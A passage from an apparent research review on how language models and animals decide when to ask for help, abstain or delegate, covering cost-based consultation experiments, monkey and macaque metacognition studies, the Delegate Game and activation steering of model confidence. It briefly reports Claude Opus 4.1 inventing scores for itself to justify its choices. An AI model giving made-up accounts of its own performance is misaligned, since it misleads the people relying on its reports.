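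1. The prompt states how accurate the model's predictions are for cases of this kind. The researchers vary this figure and record how often the model escalates. The accuracy at which it switches from escalating to acting is its threshold.
2. They then leave the figure out. The model has to rely on its own estimate, and its rate of escalation shows what that estimate is, because the earlier responses link each rate to a stated accuracy.

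Suppose a model escalates 90% of cases when the prompt gives its accuracy as 60%, half of cases when the figure is 75%, and 20% when it is 90%. Its threshold is about 75%, where it escalates half the time. If it escalates 20% of cases when the prompt gives no figure, it is acting as if it were 90% accurate. If its actual accuracy is 70%, it overestimates itself by 20 percentage points.

The thresholds ranged from 53% to over 100%. A model with a threshold above 100% would tend to escalate even if the prompt said it was always right. The models' estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76% to 97% and did not predict their thresholds. Model size and family did not predict them either. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini had thresholds 38 percentage points apart, and two Qwen3.5 models of very different sizes were 25 points apart.

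The method assumes that the model relies only on the accuracy stated in the prompt. Suppose it instead averages that figure with its own estimate of 90%, and acts when the average is above 75%. It will switch at a stated accuracy of 60%, so the experimenter will report a threshold of 60% when the true one is 75%. The self-estimate is unaffected, because a stated 90% averaged with the model's own 90% is still 90%.

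Changing the stakes can also change a model's confidence. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked six small models for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out. They then presented the same evidence together with the losses from acting wrongly and from failing to act. When the models answered without reasoning first, adding the losses moved their stated probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain. An experiment meant to change only the stakes may therefore change confidence too, and a shift of 20 points is enough to cross many decision thresholds.

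DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tried to correct the models' decisions. Stating in the prompt how bad an error is relative to an escalation helped mainly the models that reason before they answer. With both this information and extended reasoning, decisions came close to the best possible. Fine-tuning a model on worked examples of the calculation did better still. The fine-tuned model made the right choice in 98–100% of cases when errors were 2 to 50 times as bad as an escalation, including for film choices, which were not in its training.

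Those results depended on the stated accuracy. When the researchers removed it, the fine-tuned model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from there. Its share of right decisions fell to about 84%. It did worst when a mistake was four times as bad as an escalation, which puts the threshold at 75%. The invented figure often fell on the wrong side of that threshold, so only 48–68% of decisions were right. When a mistake was 50 times as bad, the threshold was 98%, and the error in the figure rarely changed the decision.

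Stated accuracy made little difference to how often six of the models escalated dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. They escalated 68–98% of cases with the accuracy figure and 71–100% without it. The models may have treated such choices as a matter for people to decide, but ordinary uncertainty could also explain most of the escalation, because they predicted people's choices correctly only 61–70% of the time when they had the figure.

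### When asking can only lose points

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* tested seven open-weight models that could either answer a multiple-choice question themselves or consult an expert. A correct answer from either source earned 1 point, and a wrong one earned nothing. Consulting the expert carried a fixed fee *c*₀ and a waiting cost *w*. The experiment combined three levels of expert accuracy *a* (60%, 80% and 95%), three fees (0, 0.1 and 0.2) and six waiting costs (from 0 to 1.5), for 54 conditions. Each model was given the same 2,291 questions in every condition.

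To measure confidence, the researchers gave each question separately, with no mention of an expert, and used the probability that the model assigned to its likeliest answer. They first rescaled these probabilities on other questions so that they matched the model's real accuracy. If *z* is this confidence, answering alone earns *z* on average and consulting earns *a* − *c*₀ − *w*. The model should therefore ask when

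*z* < *a* − *c*₀ − *w*.

Consulting an expert who is right 80% of the time is worth 0.6 if the fee is 0.1 and the penalty for waiting is 0.1, so a model that is 55% confident should ask. If the penalty for waiting doubles, consulting is worth 0.5 and the same model should answer on its own.

At the highest waiting penalty, the rule isn't needed. Asking the expert earns at most 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 points, while the model earns 0 even if it answers wrongly itself. Asking is therefore a *dominated option*, meaning that it does worse than the alternative whatever happens. Errors in the measured confidence don't matter here, because no level of doubt can justify asking. The models still asked in 20.8% to 94.1% of cases.

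| | Expected-score rule | Seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Asking at a waiting cost of 1.5 | 0% | 20.8% to 94.1% |
| Asking at a waiting cost of 0.8 | 0% | 20.3% to 96.2% |
| Change when the waiting cost rises from 0 to 0.1 | −15.6 to −10.1 points | −0.6 to +14.4 points |
| Change when free expert advice improves from 60% to 95% accuracy | +42.0 to +72.4 points | −4.3 to +5.6 points |

The oddest result is in the third row, where a small penalty for waiting raised the rate of asking by 12 points or more in four of the seven models, though it should have discouraged asking. Six of the models asked more often at the highest penalty than with no penalty.

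The models asked more often when they were less confident. When waiting was free, they asked for help with 38–98% of the questions on which they were least confident and 0–52% of those on which they were most confident. This fits the finding by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) that language models apply an implicit threshold to their internal confidence when deciding whether to answer. But this experiment varied only the price and the expert. Confidence differed because the questions differed, and the difficult questions may have had other features that prompted the models to ask.

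The researchers chose the seven models partly because they asked for help sometimes, but not always, when it was free. In a broader run on 46 models, with no fixed fee, the failure was widespread but not universal. At the highest waiting cost, 16 models clearly asked more than half the time, and another 12 clearly asked on more than 5% of questions. The remaining 18 may have asked rarely or not at all.

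### Why ask at a loss?

A model that gives up 1.5 points for an answer worth at most 1 seems to have a goal other than points, but such a dominated choice can also be a mistake. Survey researchers include dominated options to check whether people's stated preferences make sense. In *Is the value of a life or life-year saved context specific?*, 8 of 274 respondents to a health survey picked one, including a respondent who chose the more expensive programme and gave the reason "costs less". The researchers conclude that these people were careless, not irrational. Carelessness at that rate could not explain why the language models made dominated choices 20.8% of the time or more, but a systematic inability to work out the score could.

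One possible motive is to give correct answers at any price. Such a model would consult a good expert even at a loss. It should also be much more willing to consult an expert who is right 95% of the time than one who is right 60% of the time, especially when the advice is free. The last row of the table shows almost no such preference, and four of the models asked the better expert slightly less often. So this motive does not explain the results, unless the models fail to use the expert's accuracy for some other reason.

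Offloading is also an unlikely motive, because asking saved the model no writing or computation. The researchers recorded the model's choice from the first piece of text it produced, where the digits 1 to 4 meant an answer and 5 meant a request for help.

To test whether the models understood the numbers, the researchers gave them the same kind of choice without a knowledge question. The prompt stated the model's own accuracy, the expert's accuracy and the cost. All seven models picked the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time and identified the cost correctly at least 97.4% of the time. Six never misread the expert's accuracy. But the models chose the action with the higher expected score only 58.5–69.0% of the time, in a test where always asking would be right 50% of the time. When the prompt stated both expected scores, they chose correctly 83.4–99.7% of the time.

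These controls make simple misreading an unlikely explanation for most of the models, although some had trouble identifying their own stated accuracy. The main weakness was combining the numbers. A model that can't subtract a cost from an accuracy and compare the result with its confidence will sometimes ask when the help isn't worth its cost, even without a hidden motive.

Poor arithmetic doesn't explain why a small cost would increase asking, because it should make a model's responses to price weak or erratic. Even when the prompt gave the expected score from consulting, introducing the first cost still raised asking in all seven models, by 0.7 to 12.0 points. The wording of the prompt offers a better explanation, since mentioning the expert's reply may itself cue a model to ask for it. In one control, consulting carried no deduction and the prompt added only that the expert would reply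 after 0 seconds. That addition still raised asking by 0.7 to 23.0 points in five of the seven models.

Moving the deduction tests whether a model tracks which action loses points. If answering alone loses *x* points, an agent should ask when *z* − *x* < *a*, so a larger deduction should now encourage asking. If only wrong answers lose *x*, it should ask when *z* < (*a* + *x*)/(1 + *x*). Only Qwen3-32B came close to the predicted change when the deduction moved to all independent answers. When the deduction applied only to wrong answers, Qwen3-32B and SmolLM3-3B changed in the wrong direction. In a separate test, the researchers described the deduction as battery use while the model answered alone. As this deduction rose from 0.1 to 1.5 points, Qwen3-14B's asking rate should have risen by 71.4 percentage points, but it fell by 0.2. The models' decisions depended much less on who or what incurred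 the deduction than the scoring rules required.

General caution about mistakes might also lead a model to seek help whatever the penalty for asking. If caution is the reason, models should also decline to answer when mistakes are heavily penalized. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for declining, and deducted between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 100, a model should decline unless it is at least 99% confident. On a very hard exam, the models' average stated confidence was between 51% and 94% under high penalties, but they almost never declined. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the models are insensitive to penalties in general rather than cautious.

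All of the main tests in the consultation study had reasoning switched off, so the models could not write down a subtraction before choosing. Yamin and colleagues measured how much this matters on their own task. Without step-by-step reasoning, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted the probability it had just stated. With reasoning, the figure fell to 5–8% in three of the larger models but was still 15–50% in smaller ones. Without reasoning, the models also rarely detected when the prompt left out one of the costs, correctly identifying what was missing, if anything, in only 11–43% of cases.

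Reasoning can be enough on a simple problem. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) gave models a set of boxes, one of which held a prize. A model could commit to a box or open one to check it, and each check multiplied the prize by a fixed factor below one. The best strategy is to commit as soon as one box's probability of holding the prize exceeds that factor, and otherwise to check the most likely box. Qwen3-8B, a small model, could follow this strategy when it reasoned and the prompt stated the probabilities. But two of the models that almost never declined to answer in the penalty experiment were reasoning models, so reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model will take penalties into account.

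The loss-making requests are therefore poor evidence of a motive that competes with the score. The models' inability to combine the numbers in one step and their sensitivity to wording explain most of what the controls found. A trained habit of consulting experts could still be part of the cause, since no control removed only that habit. The most useful next test would be to run the dominated condition on the same models with reasoning switched on. If a model wrote out the loss correctly and still asked for help, the request would be much harder to explain as a mistake.

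### Tracing the effect inside the model

The researchers also used *activation patching* to examine where in the model the price and the wording take effect. They ran a model on the same question under two conditions, such as with a free expert and with an expensive one. They copied part of the model's internal state from one run into the other and measured how far the choice between asking and answering shifted. As a control, they made random changes of the same size to the internal state.

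In two of the three models tested, copying the state at either the number that gave the cost or the end of the prompt reproduced some of the effect of introducing a cost. In all three models, the effect of describing the cost as a wait appeared only at the end of the prompt. Half of the 36 comparisons gave clear effects when the researchers copied in either direction.

Random changes to the model did not produce the shifts, so the shifts don't come merely from disturbing it. But this is only weak evidence about motive, because either a state that represents "asking is expensive" or one that represents "the prompt mentions a cost" could carry the effect from one run to the other.

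### The same score in different terms

An agent that only maximizes its expected score should make the same choice whenever asking for help yields the same expected score. A free expert who is right 80% of the time is worth 0.80 points, and so is one who is right 95% of the time and charges a fee of 0.15. Testing for this *matched-score consistency* doesn't require measuring the agent's confidence, as long as the question stays the same. Qwen3-4B failed the test. When the expert's accuracy and fee rose by equal amounts, starting from free help, it asked 7.6 percentage points more often. Replacing a waiting cost with an equal fixed fee also changed some models' decisions.

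Consistency alone proves little, because an agent that always asks is perfectly consistent. The researchers fine-tuned three models with three different methods and measured *regret*, the expected score a model gives up by choosing the worse action. Regret fell by 59–87% on new questions with similar prices, even though the share of matched groups in which a model's choices varied rose from 5–10% to 11–31%.

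Both changes can come from a model that has begun to respond to prices but weighs them incorrectly. Suppose a trained model counts every cost at 1.5 times its true size. It values an 80% expert with a cost of 0.10 at 0.65, and a 95% expert with a cost of 0.25 at 0.575, though both are really worth 0.70. If the model is 60% confident, it asks the cheaper expert but not the more accurate one. Before training, the model ignored costs and asked both, which was more consistent, but it would have asked at any price.

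Lower regret doesn't prove that a model weighs confidence against price either. In one control, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on prompts in which the displayed accuracies and costs no longer matched the right answers, so it could not learn to use them. Its regret still fell by 56%, compared with 80% after proper training with the same method. It was also almost perfectly consistent, choosing differently in under 1% of matched groups, because it hardly responded to the conditions. A model that learned nothing about prices could therefore achieve more than half of the improvement, perhaps just by asking less often overall.

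At waiting costs of 0.4 to 0.7, which were higher than those in training, properly trained versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it had less regret than before training, but SmolLM3-3B had more. A model that had learned to subtract the waiting cost should have handled these higher costs too.

Eight models answered 2,000 trivia questions and could consult a larger model that was right about 64% of the time. A simple program then applied the expected-score rule to choose between each model's stored answer and the larger model's. It earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models earned when they chose between the same answers themselves. A program that used only each model's average accuracy, and ignored its confidence on individual questions, did just as well, so nearly all of the gain came from handling the price correctly.

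## Experiments that rule out surface cues

The models that consulted an expert at a loss asked more often when they were less confident, but they may have been reacting to how the questions looked. Hard questions are often long, technical or about an obscure subject, and an agent can learn to ask for help whenever it sees one. A visible feature that triggers asking is a *surface cue*. An agent that relies on surface cues will ask for help with long questions it could have answered and won't ask about short ones it gets wrong.

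Psychologists who study animals faced this problem first, since a monkey cannot explain why it turned down a test. They use the term *metacognition* for the ability to monitor one's own knowledge and act on the result. Many of their experiments try to show that an animal's choices depend on what it knows rather than on something an observer could also see.

### Declining a memory test

Much of this work builds on Robert Hampton's *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* (2001). A monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, could earn food by picking it out from several others. On some trials it could decline the test and get a less preferred food instead. On the rest it had to take the test. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a later study of an arctic fox, reports that Hampton's monkeys were less accurate after long delays and declined tests at those delays, but still did well on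 the long-delay tests they chose to take.

The argument depends on comparing chosen tests with forced ones separately for each delay. Suppose a monkey remembers the picture on 80% of trials after a short delay and 20% after a long one, and guesses among four pictures when it has forgotten. It could decline tests at random but more often after long delays, or it could decline exactly the tests for which it has forgotten the picture.

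| | Short delay | Long delay | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests declined, under either strategy | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Accuracy on forced tests | 85% | 40% | 62.5% |
| Accuracy on chosen tests, going by the delay | 85% | 40% | 76% |
| Accuracy on chosen tests, going by memory | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Both strategies lead to the same number of refusals and better overall results on chosen tests than on forced ones. But only a monkey that goes by its memory still does better on chosen tests when the delay is the same. Hampton's monkeys stayed accurate after long delays, which fits going by memory.

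Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, varied the difficulty of a test in a way the screen doesn't reveal. Six monkeys saw five pictures in a row, drawn from a set of 6,000, and then had to say which of two had come first. This is harder when the two pictures appeared close together in the sequence, but the screen shows two pictures either way. A right answer earned two food pellets, a wrong one earned nothing and a time-out, and declining the test earned one pellet. A guess is right half the time, so it also earns one pellet on average, and only the time-out makes declining better than guessing. Even so, the monkeys declined most often when the pictures had been close together, and they were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they were forced to take.

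Hesitation is a poor explanation for when the monkeys declined. They took longer to decline (1.57 seconds) than to accept (1.37 seconds), so a monkey might have noticed its own slowness and declined because of it. But their speed did not vary reliably with the distance between the pictures, while their refusals did. With only six monkeys, a small effect of distance on speed could have gone unnoticed.

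Another explanation is *response competition*. An animal that knows the answer reaches for it at once, while one that doesn't has no strong urge to reach for anything and ends up pressing the other button. Templer and colleagues made this explanation less likely by keeping the two pictures unresponsive to touch until the monkey had accepted the test.

### Bets, hints and helpers

A cue learned in one task should be of little use in another. Kornell, Son and Terrace (2007), in *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys*, trained rhesus monkeys to bet on their answers in perceptual tasks, then gave them a memory task. The monkeys saw a series of pictures and had to find one of them among nine. After answering, but before learning the result, they chose between a high-risk bet, which won three tokens for a right answer and lost three for a wrong one, and a low-risk bet, which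 always won one. The high-risk bet earns more on average only when the chance of being right is above two-thirds. The monkeys chose it more often after right answers than after wrong ones, although they had learned to bet on a different kind of problem.

The monkeys bet after answering, so here too they could have relied on their own hesitation. In one version of the task in Brown's thesis, *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks*, monkeys chose whether to take a memory test before it appeared, so they had few outward cues. They still declined more of the difficult tests. But Hampton (2019) reports that such choices improve monkeys' accuracy more when the test is already in view. Monkeys may therefore use both what they remember and what they see.

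Kornell and colleagues also let monkeys ask for hints while learning to touch pictures in a fixed order. A hint showed the next correct picture but meant a less preferred reward at the end. The monkeys asked for fewer hints as they learned the order. Asking for a hint is closer to a query than opting out is, because the monkey gets an answer it can use. But the decline in hints is also easier to explain without appealing to confidence, because as a monkey improves, going without hints earns it the better reward more often.

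In *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task*, Beran, Decker and colleagues (2012) gave children of about four and a half a similar choice. The children sorted presents in 20 shades from blue to pink between two mice, and could hand any present to a "Helper", who always passed it to the right mouse. The 17 children in the analysis used the Helper most for the middle shades, where they made the most mistakes. They received stickers whatever they did, so they were not rewarded for asking. But the shade was in plain view, and there were no forced trials to compare with. A child following the rule that purplish presents go to the Helper would have produced the same pattern.

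### Learning from rewards alone

The main alternative to metacognition is the *associative account*. Suppose a monkey has to classify patches of dots as sparse or dense, and a right answer is worth 1, a mistake −1 and declining 0.2. If it is right 95% of the time about very dense patches, answering is worth 0.9 on average. If it is right 55% of the time near the borderline, answering is worth 0.1, less than declining. The monkey can learn to decline borderline patches from the average reward at each density, without consulting its confidence about the patch in front of it.

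In *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010) tried to keep monkeys and people from linking each stimulus to its feedback. They withheld feedback until the end of a block of trials, then gave it in a different order. Both species still declined the hardest trials. Le Pelley (2012) argued in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?* that simple reinforcement learning can explain this result too.

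A stronger test gives each animal only one trial, so it cannot learn the right response during the experiment. In *Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys*, each of 120 monkeys made a single decision about where to find food that a person appeared to hide. Monkeys that had seen the hiding place tended to search there, while those whose view had been blocked tended to look first from a central spot where they could check both possible places. They may still have learned from ordinary life that it helps to look around after something blocks their view.

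Basile, Schroeder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of seven hypotheses for metamemory performance in rhesus monkeys*, tested the rival explanations. Their monkeys could take a memory test at once or see the answer again first. The researchers varied the task so that each hypothesis predicted different behavior. For example, a monkey that merely searches until it finds something should behave differently from one whose responses compete, or one that repeats whatever used to earn a reward. The monkeys asked to see the answer when their memory was poor, whether it had faded or the experimenters had weakened it. The results supported memory monitoring and none of the six other hypotheses.

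According to *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024), researchers now agree that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their own thinking, and that simple association cannot fully explain the results. Some of the best evidence comes from monkeys with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex. Their memories were intact, but they misjudged them and acted as if they didn't know answers they remembered.

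The philosopher Peter Carruthers objected in *Meta-cognition in animals* (2008) that an animal can respond to a weak belief without knowing that the belief is weak. In later work with Williams, he proposed that ignorance makes an animal curious or anxious, and that it acts on this feeling without thinking about its own mind. This is a serious objection to the claim that monkeys are aware of what they know. But it has little bearing on their motive in the functional sense, which requires only that they would stop looking if their belief were stronger.

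Monkeys' confidence, like people's, depends partly on how visually striking the material is, even when this is misleading (Ferrigno et al., 2019). A surface cue can therefore affect asking by changing confidence, so an experiment that removes every effect of visible features may also remove part of the agent's real confidence. It is worth separating cases where the cue changes the agent's estimate of being right from cases where it triggers the request directly.

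### Wild macaques and hidden peanuts

Another test is to vary the effort of looking and the value of the food, because an animal that follows a fixed cue has no reason to adjust to either. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques*, did this with ten free-ranging monkeys on Awaji Island. The experimenter hid food in one of four tubes, and the monkey could bend down and look inside before choosing one. Sometimes the experimenter visibly put a hand to one tube. At other times she reached into all four, so the monkey could not tell where the food was. She raised the tubes to make looking easier or lowered them to make it harder. The food was either a peanut, the monkeys' favourite, or a piece of carrot or sweet potato.

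The table shows how often the monkeys looked before choosing.

| | Location known | Location unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Looking is easy, ordinary food | 56% | 92% |
| Looking is hard, ordinary food | 29% | 73% |
| Looking is easy, peanut | 54% | 92% |
| Looking is hard, peanut | 37% | 69% |

When monkeys didn't know where the food was, they found it 82% of the time if they looked and 25% of the time if they didn't, the rate expected from guessing. They looked more often when they needed to, and eight of the ten did so reliably across all conditions combined.

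The effect of effort is less convincing. Subias and colleagues argue that a monkey that follows a learned cue should ignore the height of the tubes or respond to it equally whether the location is known or unknown. A monkey that monitors its knowledge should mainly cut out unnecessary looks. Five monkeys tended to do this, three of them significantly, but as a group the monkeys looked less in both situations when looking took more effort. The odds of looking fell slightly more when the location was unknown (by a factor of 4.3) than when it was known (3.1). Some overall effect of effort is also unsurprising, because the experimenter chose the two heights for each monkey by finding one at which it looked often and one at which it looked less.

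The stakes made no difference at group level. Of 40 comparisons for individual monkeys, two showed significantly less looking when a peanut was at stake and one showed significantly more. Chance alone would produce about two significant results. Earlier studies of great apes gave a clearer result. When looking took more effort, the apes cut back on unnecessary looks but kept looking when they had to.

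Macaques that had watched the food go into a tube still looked 44% of the time. They evidently remembered where it was, since 95% of their first looks went to the right tube. When they didn't look, they chose correctly 99% of the time, so looking could improve their chances by only one percentage point. They may have been double-checking, or they may simply like looking at food.

An experiment can also miss selective asking if asking takes too much or too little effort. Yuki, Sakurai and Yanagihara (2023), in *Rats adaptively seek information to accommodate a lack of information*, suggest that crows and capuchin monkeys looked into tubes almost regardless of what they knew partly because looking took hardly any effort. In an earlier maze experiment, rats did not look over a barrier at a signal, perhaps because they would be right half the time without looking. Yuki and colleagues gave six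 rats a task in which they had to turn round to see whether a dim light had come on behind them. The rats turned round more often than in a version where the signal was obvious, and did so less as they learned the timing. The box looked the same throughout, so no cue in the set-up explains the decline, although the rats may just have learned that turning round wasted time.

### Delegating to a teammate

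Surface cues are an even greater problem with language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about which subjects people find hard. A model can predict that someone in its place would be unsure without estimating its own chances of success. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, borrows the animal researchers' method of studying choices instead of self-reports.

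In his Delegate Game, a model first answers a set of difficult questions alone. In the game, it sees questions from that set again and either answers each one or passes it to a teammate. The goal is for the two of them to get as many right as possible. The prompt includes a record of 50 other questions from the set, with the model's answers and whether the teammate was right. This gives the model evidence of how good the teammate is, but no feedback on its own answers.

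A model can raise its team's score by predicting which questions it will get wrong. If it and its teammate are each right half the time, and the model delegates exactly the questions it would get wrong, the team will score 75%. If it delegates at random, the team will score 50%.

To find out whether models delegate because of their own chances, Ackerman calculates the *partial correlation* between answering a question in the game and having got it right when alone. This is the correlation that remains after allowing for other variables. With one control variable, it is

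(*r*₁₂ − *r*₁₃*r*₂₃)/√((1 − *r*₁₃²)(1 − *r*₂₃²)),

where *r*₁₂ is the ordinary correlation between the two quantities of interest, and *r*₁₃ and *r*₂₃ are their correlations with the control. If answering and being right have a correlation of 0.4, but each also has a correlation of 0.5 with how easy the question looks, the partial correlation is only 0.2.

Ackerman's controls include topic, question length, answer type and the share of characters that aren't letters. For some models, they also include a stricter control, the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. If a model delegates only because a question seems hard for people in general, this guess should explain its decisions to delegate.

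Many of the models showed some effect that the controls did not remove, and newer models generally showed more. But the highest partial correlation between a model's decisions and its having been right, on any of the four question sets, was about 0.3. Having been right therefore accounted for at most about 9% of the variation in decisions that remained after the controls. Few models showed a reliable effect on all four sets. The newest models in the study date from August 2025, so current ones may do better.

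The correlation is low partly because correctness is a poor measure of a model's confidence. A model can be right by luck or confidently wrong, so even perfect use of its confidence would not produce a correlation of 1. Where possible, Ackerman replaced correctness with the entropy of the model's probabilities for the possible answers, measured when it worked alone. The best partial correlation rose to nearly 0.5, which accounts for about a quarter of the remaining variation.

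Visible features often predicted delegation at least as well, and the models often misused them. Nearly 30% of the features that predicted delegation were associated with questions the model answered more accurately than usual. For example, several models delegated more when the answer was a number, although they were good at those questions. Such mistakes are hard to explain unless the models were relying on how the questions looked.

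Some models hardly delegated even when their teammate had never been wrong. Delegating carried no penalty, so these models had little to lose by passing on every question. This is the reverse of the consultation experiment, in which models gave up more for help than it could be worth. OpenAI's models almost always leaned towards answering, while xAI's Grok 3 leaned towards delegating and passed questions to a teammate who had been right on only five out of 50. Ackerman suggests that these habits come from training after the main phase, and that they may explain why GPT-5 did badly in the game despite its ability. A model can have usable confidence and still ask for help too rarely because its threshold for asking is wrong. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever led its team to a better score than the stronger player would have achieved alone, with gains of 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two question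 sets.

Something like response competition could also affect when models delegate. In the main game, the model writes either an answer or the symbol for delegating, so a strong tendency towards one answer could keep it from delegating without any self-monitoring. In a control version, selected models first wrote only whether they would answer or delegate. The effect became smaller but generally remained.

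The models' explanations were no help. When Claude Opus 4.1 was allowed to comment on its choices, it sometimes made up a score for itself on the 50 questions in the record. One reply gave 11 out of 50 as a reason to delegate, and another gave 32 out of 50 as a reason not to.

### Confidence measured before the option exists

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) change the model's internal state. Their experiment has four phases, all using multiple-choice factual questions.

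In the first phase, the model had to choose one of four answers and could not abstain, as in Hampton's forced tests. The researchers rescaled the probability it gave its chosen answer to match real accuracy. This gave a measure of confidence that the option to abstain could not have influenced.

In the second phase, the same 1,000 questions came with a fifth option for abstaining. The prompt encouraged its use with the advice "It's better to be safe than sorry." GPT-4o, a model from 2024, abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence from the first phase predicted which ones, and the researchers compared it with three rivals:

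- the difficulty of the question, measured as GPT-4o's accuracy over 20 further runs with the answers in different positions
- how closely the question matched articles that a Wikipedia search returned
- ten numbers that summarise the question's wording and topic.

With all of these predictors in one statistical analysis, the model's confidence had about ten times the effect of any other. The difficulty score is the most useful comparison because it corresponds to the delay in Hampton's experiment. Two questions can be equally hard on average while the model is sure of one and not the other, and its confidence on the particular occasion mattered more than average difficulty.

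The control for wording is weaker. The ten numbers that summarise the full description of the questions keep only 23% of its variation, so the control could have missed a cue in the other 77%. Confidence also left most of the behaviour unexplained. The pseudo-*R*², where 1 would be perfect prediction, was 0.11 for confidence alone and 0.14 for all the predictors together.

Kumaran and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o was as likely to answer as to abstain when its confidence was 77%. This figure depends on which other predictors the calculation includes. The coefficients they report for confidence alone give 56% (2.746/4.871).

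### Turning confidence up and down

The third phase used *activation steering*, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal state while it processes a prompt. This requires access to that state, so the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, whose weights are public.

The researchers made the pattern from questions that Gemma had answered correctly when it could also abstain. For each question, they calculated a margin, the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. They averaged Gemma's internal state over 25 questions with a large margin, then subtracted its average over 25 questions with a small margin. Adding the resulting pattern to Gemma's internal state should make Gemma more confident, and subtracting it should make Gemma less confident.

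On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained about 28% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. The questions were the same in all three conditions, so surface cues cannot explain the difference.

Steering changed the accuracy of Gemma's answers much less than it changed how often Gemma answered. Under the strongest low-confidence steering, Gemma answered a third of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. Under the strongest high-confidence steering, it answered nearly all the questions and got 53.7% of those right, which implies an accuracy of about 51% on the additional questions. Gemma's confidence therefore strongly influenced whether it answered but only moderately predicted whether its answer would be right.

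### A change in confidence or a change in the rule?

Steering could have changed either the model's confidence or the threshold of confidence it needs to answer. For example, a model that is 60% confident and needs 70% to answer will start answering if its confidence rises to 75% or its threshold falls to 50%. Kumaran and colleagues used a *mediation analysis*, which divides an effect among the routes it may have taken, to separate these possibilities.

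The test for the first route measured how far steering moved probability from abstaining to the best answer. The test for the second compared two fitted curves relating confidence to abstention, one with steering and one without. If Gemma was more likely to abstain at the same confidence when steered, steering had changed the rule linking confidence to abstention.

Each unit of steering towards high confidence raised measured confidence by 0.11, and each full point of measured confidence lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 5.15. Multiplying the unrounded figures gives an effect of −0.55 through confidence, which is 67% of the total effect of −0.82. The same calculation gives 26% for the change in the rule. Another −0.32 came through neither confidence nor the rule. The three parts add up to more than the total because effects on log-odds don't simply add, so the percentages are better read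 as a ranking than as shares of a whole.

The 67% has a more basic problem. Gemma chose whichever of the five options had the highest probability, so it abstained only when abstaining was more probable than the best answer. The first measure is the change in the gap between those two probabilities, so it was bound to predict abstention very well, whatever had moved the gap. If steering had made abstaining less probable without changing Gemma's confidence in its answers, much of the effect would still have counted as a change in confidence.

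This is a real possibility because of how the researchers built the pattern. The high-confidence questions had a higher probability of the best answer than the low-confidence ones (0.64 versus 0.29), but also a lower probability of abstaining (0.12 versus 0.27). The pattern may therefore contain some reluctance to abstain as well as confidence in the answer. Kumaran and colleagues chose these questions so that the pattern would come from the situation in which they meant to use it. A pattern made from first-phase questions, which had no option to abstain, would be a cleaner test of confidence.

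### Following an instructed threshold

In the fourth phase, the researchers left the model's internal state alone and tried to change its rule for when to answer. They told it to answer only if its confidence was above a stated threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. Higher thresholds led to more abstention, and GPT-4o's first-phase confidence affected abstention about as much as the threshold did.

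It did not follow the instruction exactly. In the fitted model, the threshold at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain is roughly

1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

with both in per cent. At 80% confidence this gives 46%, so GPT-4o was already abstaining half the time when the instructions told it to answer at anything above 46%. Below about 54% confidence, it would usually abstain even with a threshold of zero. An observer who assumed that it was obeying the stated threshold would conclude that it was much less confident than it was.

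The researchers also showed each model its own first-phase answer and asked how likely that answer was to be right. This stated confidence predicted accuracy less well than the probabilities did, but it helped predict abstention in all four models even after controlling for those probabilities. A single number taken from a model's output therefore probably doesn't capture all of the confidence the model acts on.

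### From abstaining to asking

The model received no answer from anyone in any of the four phases, even the fourth, where the prompt described the fifth option as seeking advice from an all-knowing model. A model that abstains can ignore the expert's accuracy and price, which the models in the consultation experiment handled badly. Delegating is a little closer to asking, since the teammate's answer counts, but the model is asking the teammate to take over and learns nothing from it. The monkeys that looked into tubes or took hints did get information they could use.

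The causal evidence also comes from one model. Confidence predicted abstention in Gemma, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen, but the researchers steered only Gemma. They left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on just 4% of questions. Gemma largely ignored the original instructions about thresholds, so they tried 20 rewordings and kept the one that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold. Confidence may guide abstention only when the model and prompt make abstaining a real possibility.

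Showing that confidence affects whether a model asks for help doesn't exclude other causes. A model that asks out of habit, or because a rule requires it, may also ask more when its confidence falls. Uncertainty also can't lead a model to ask when it has no doubts, as with the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin.

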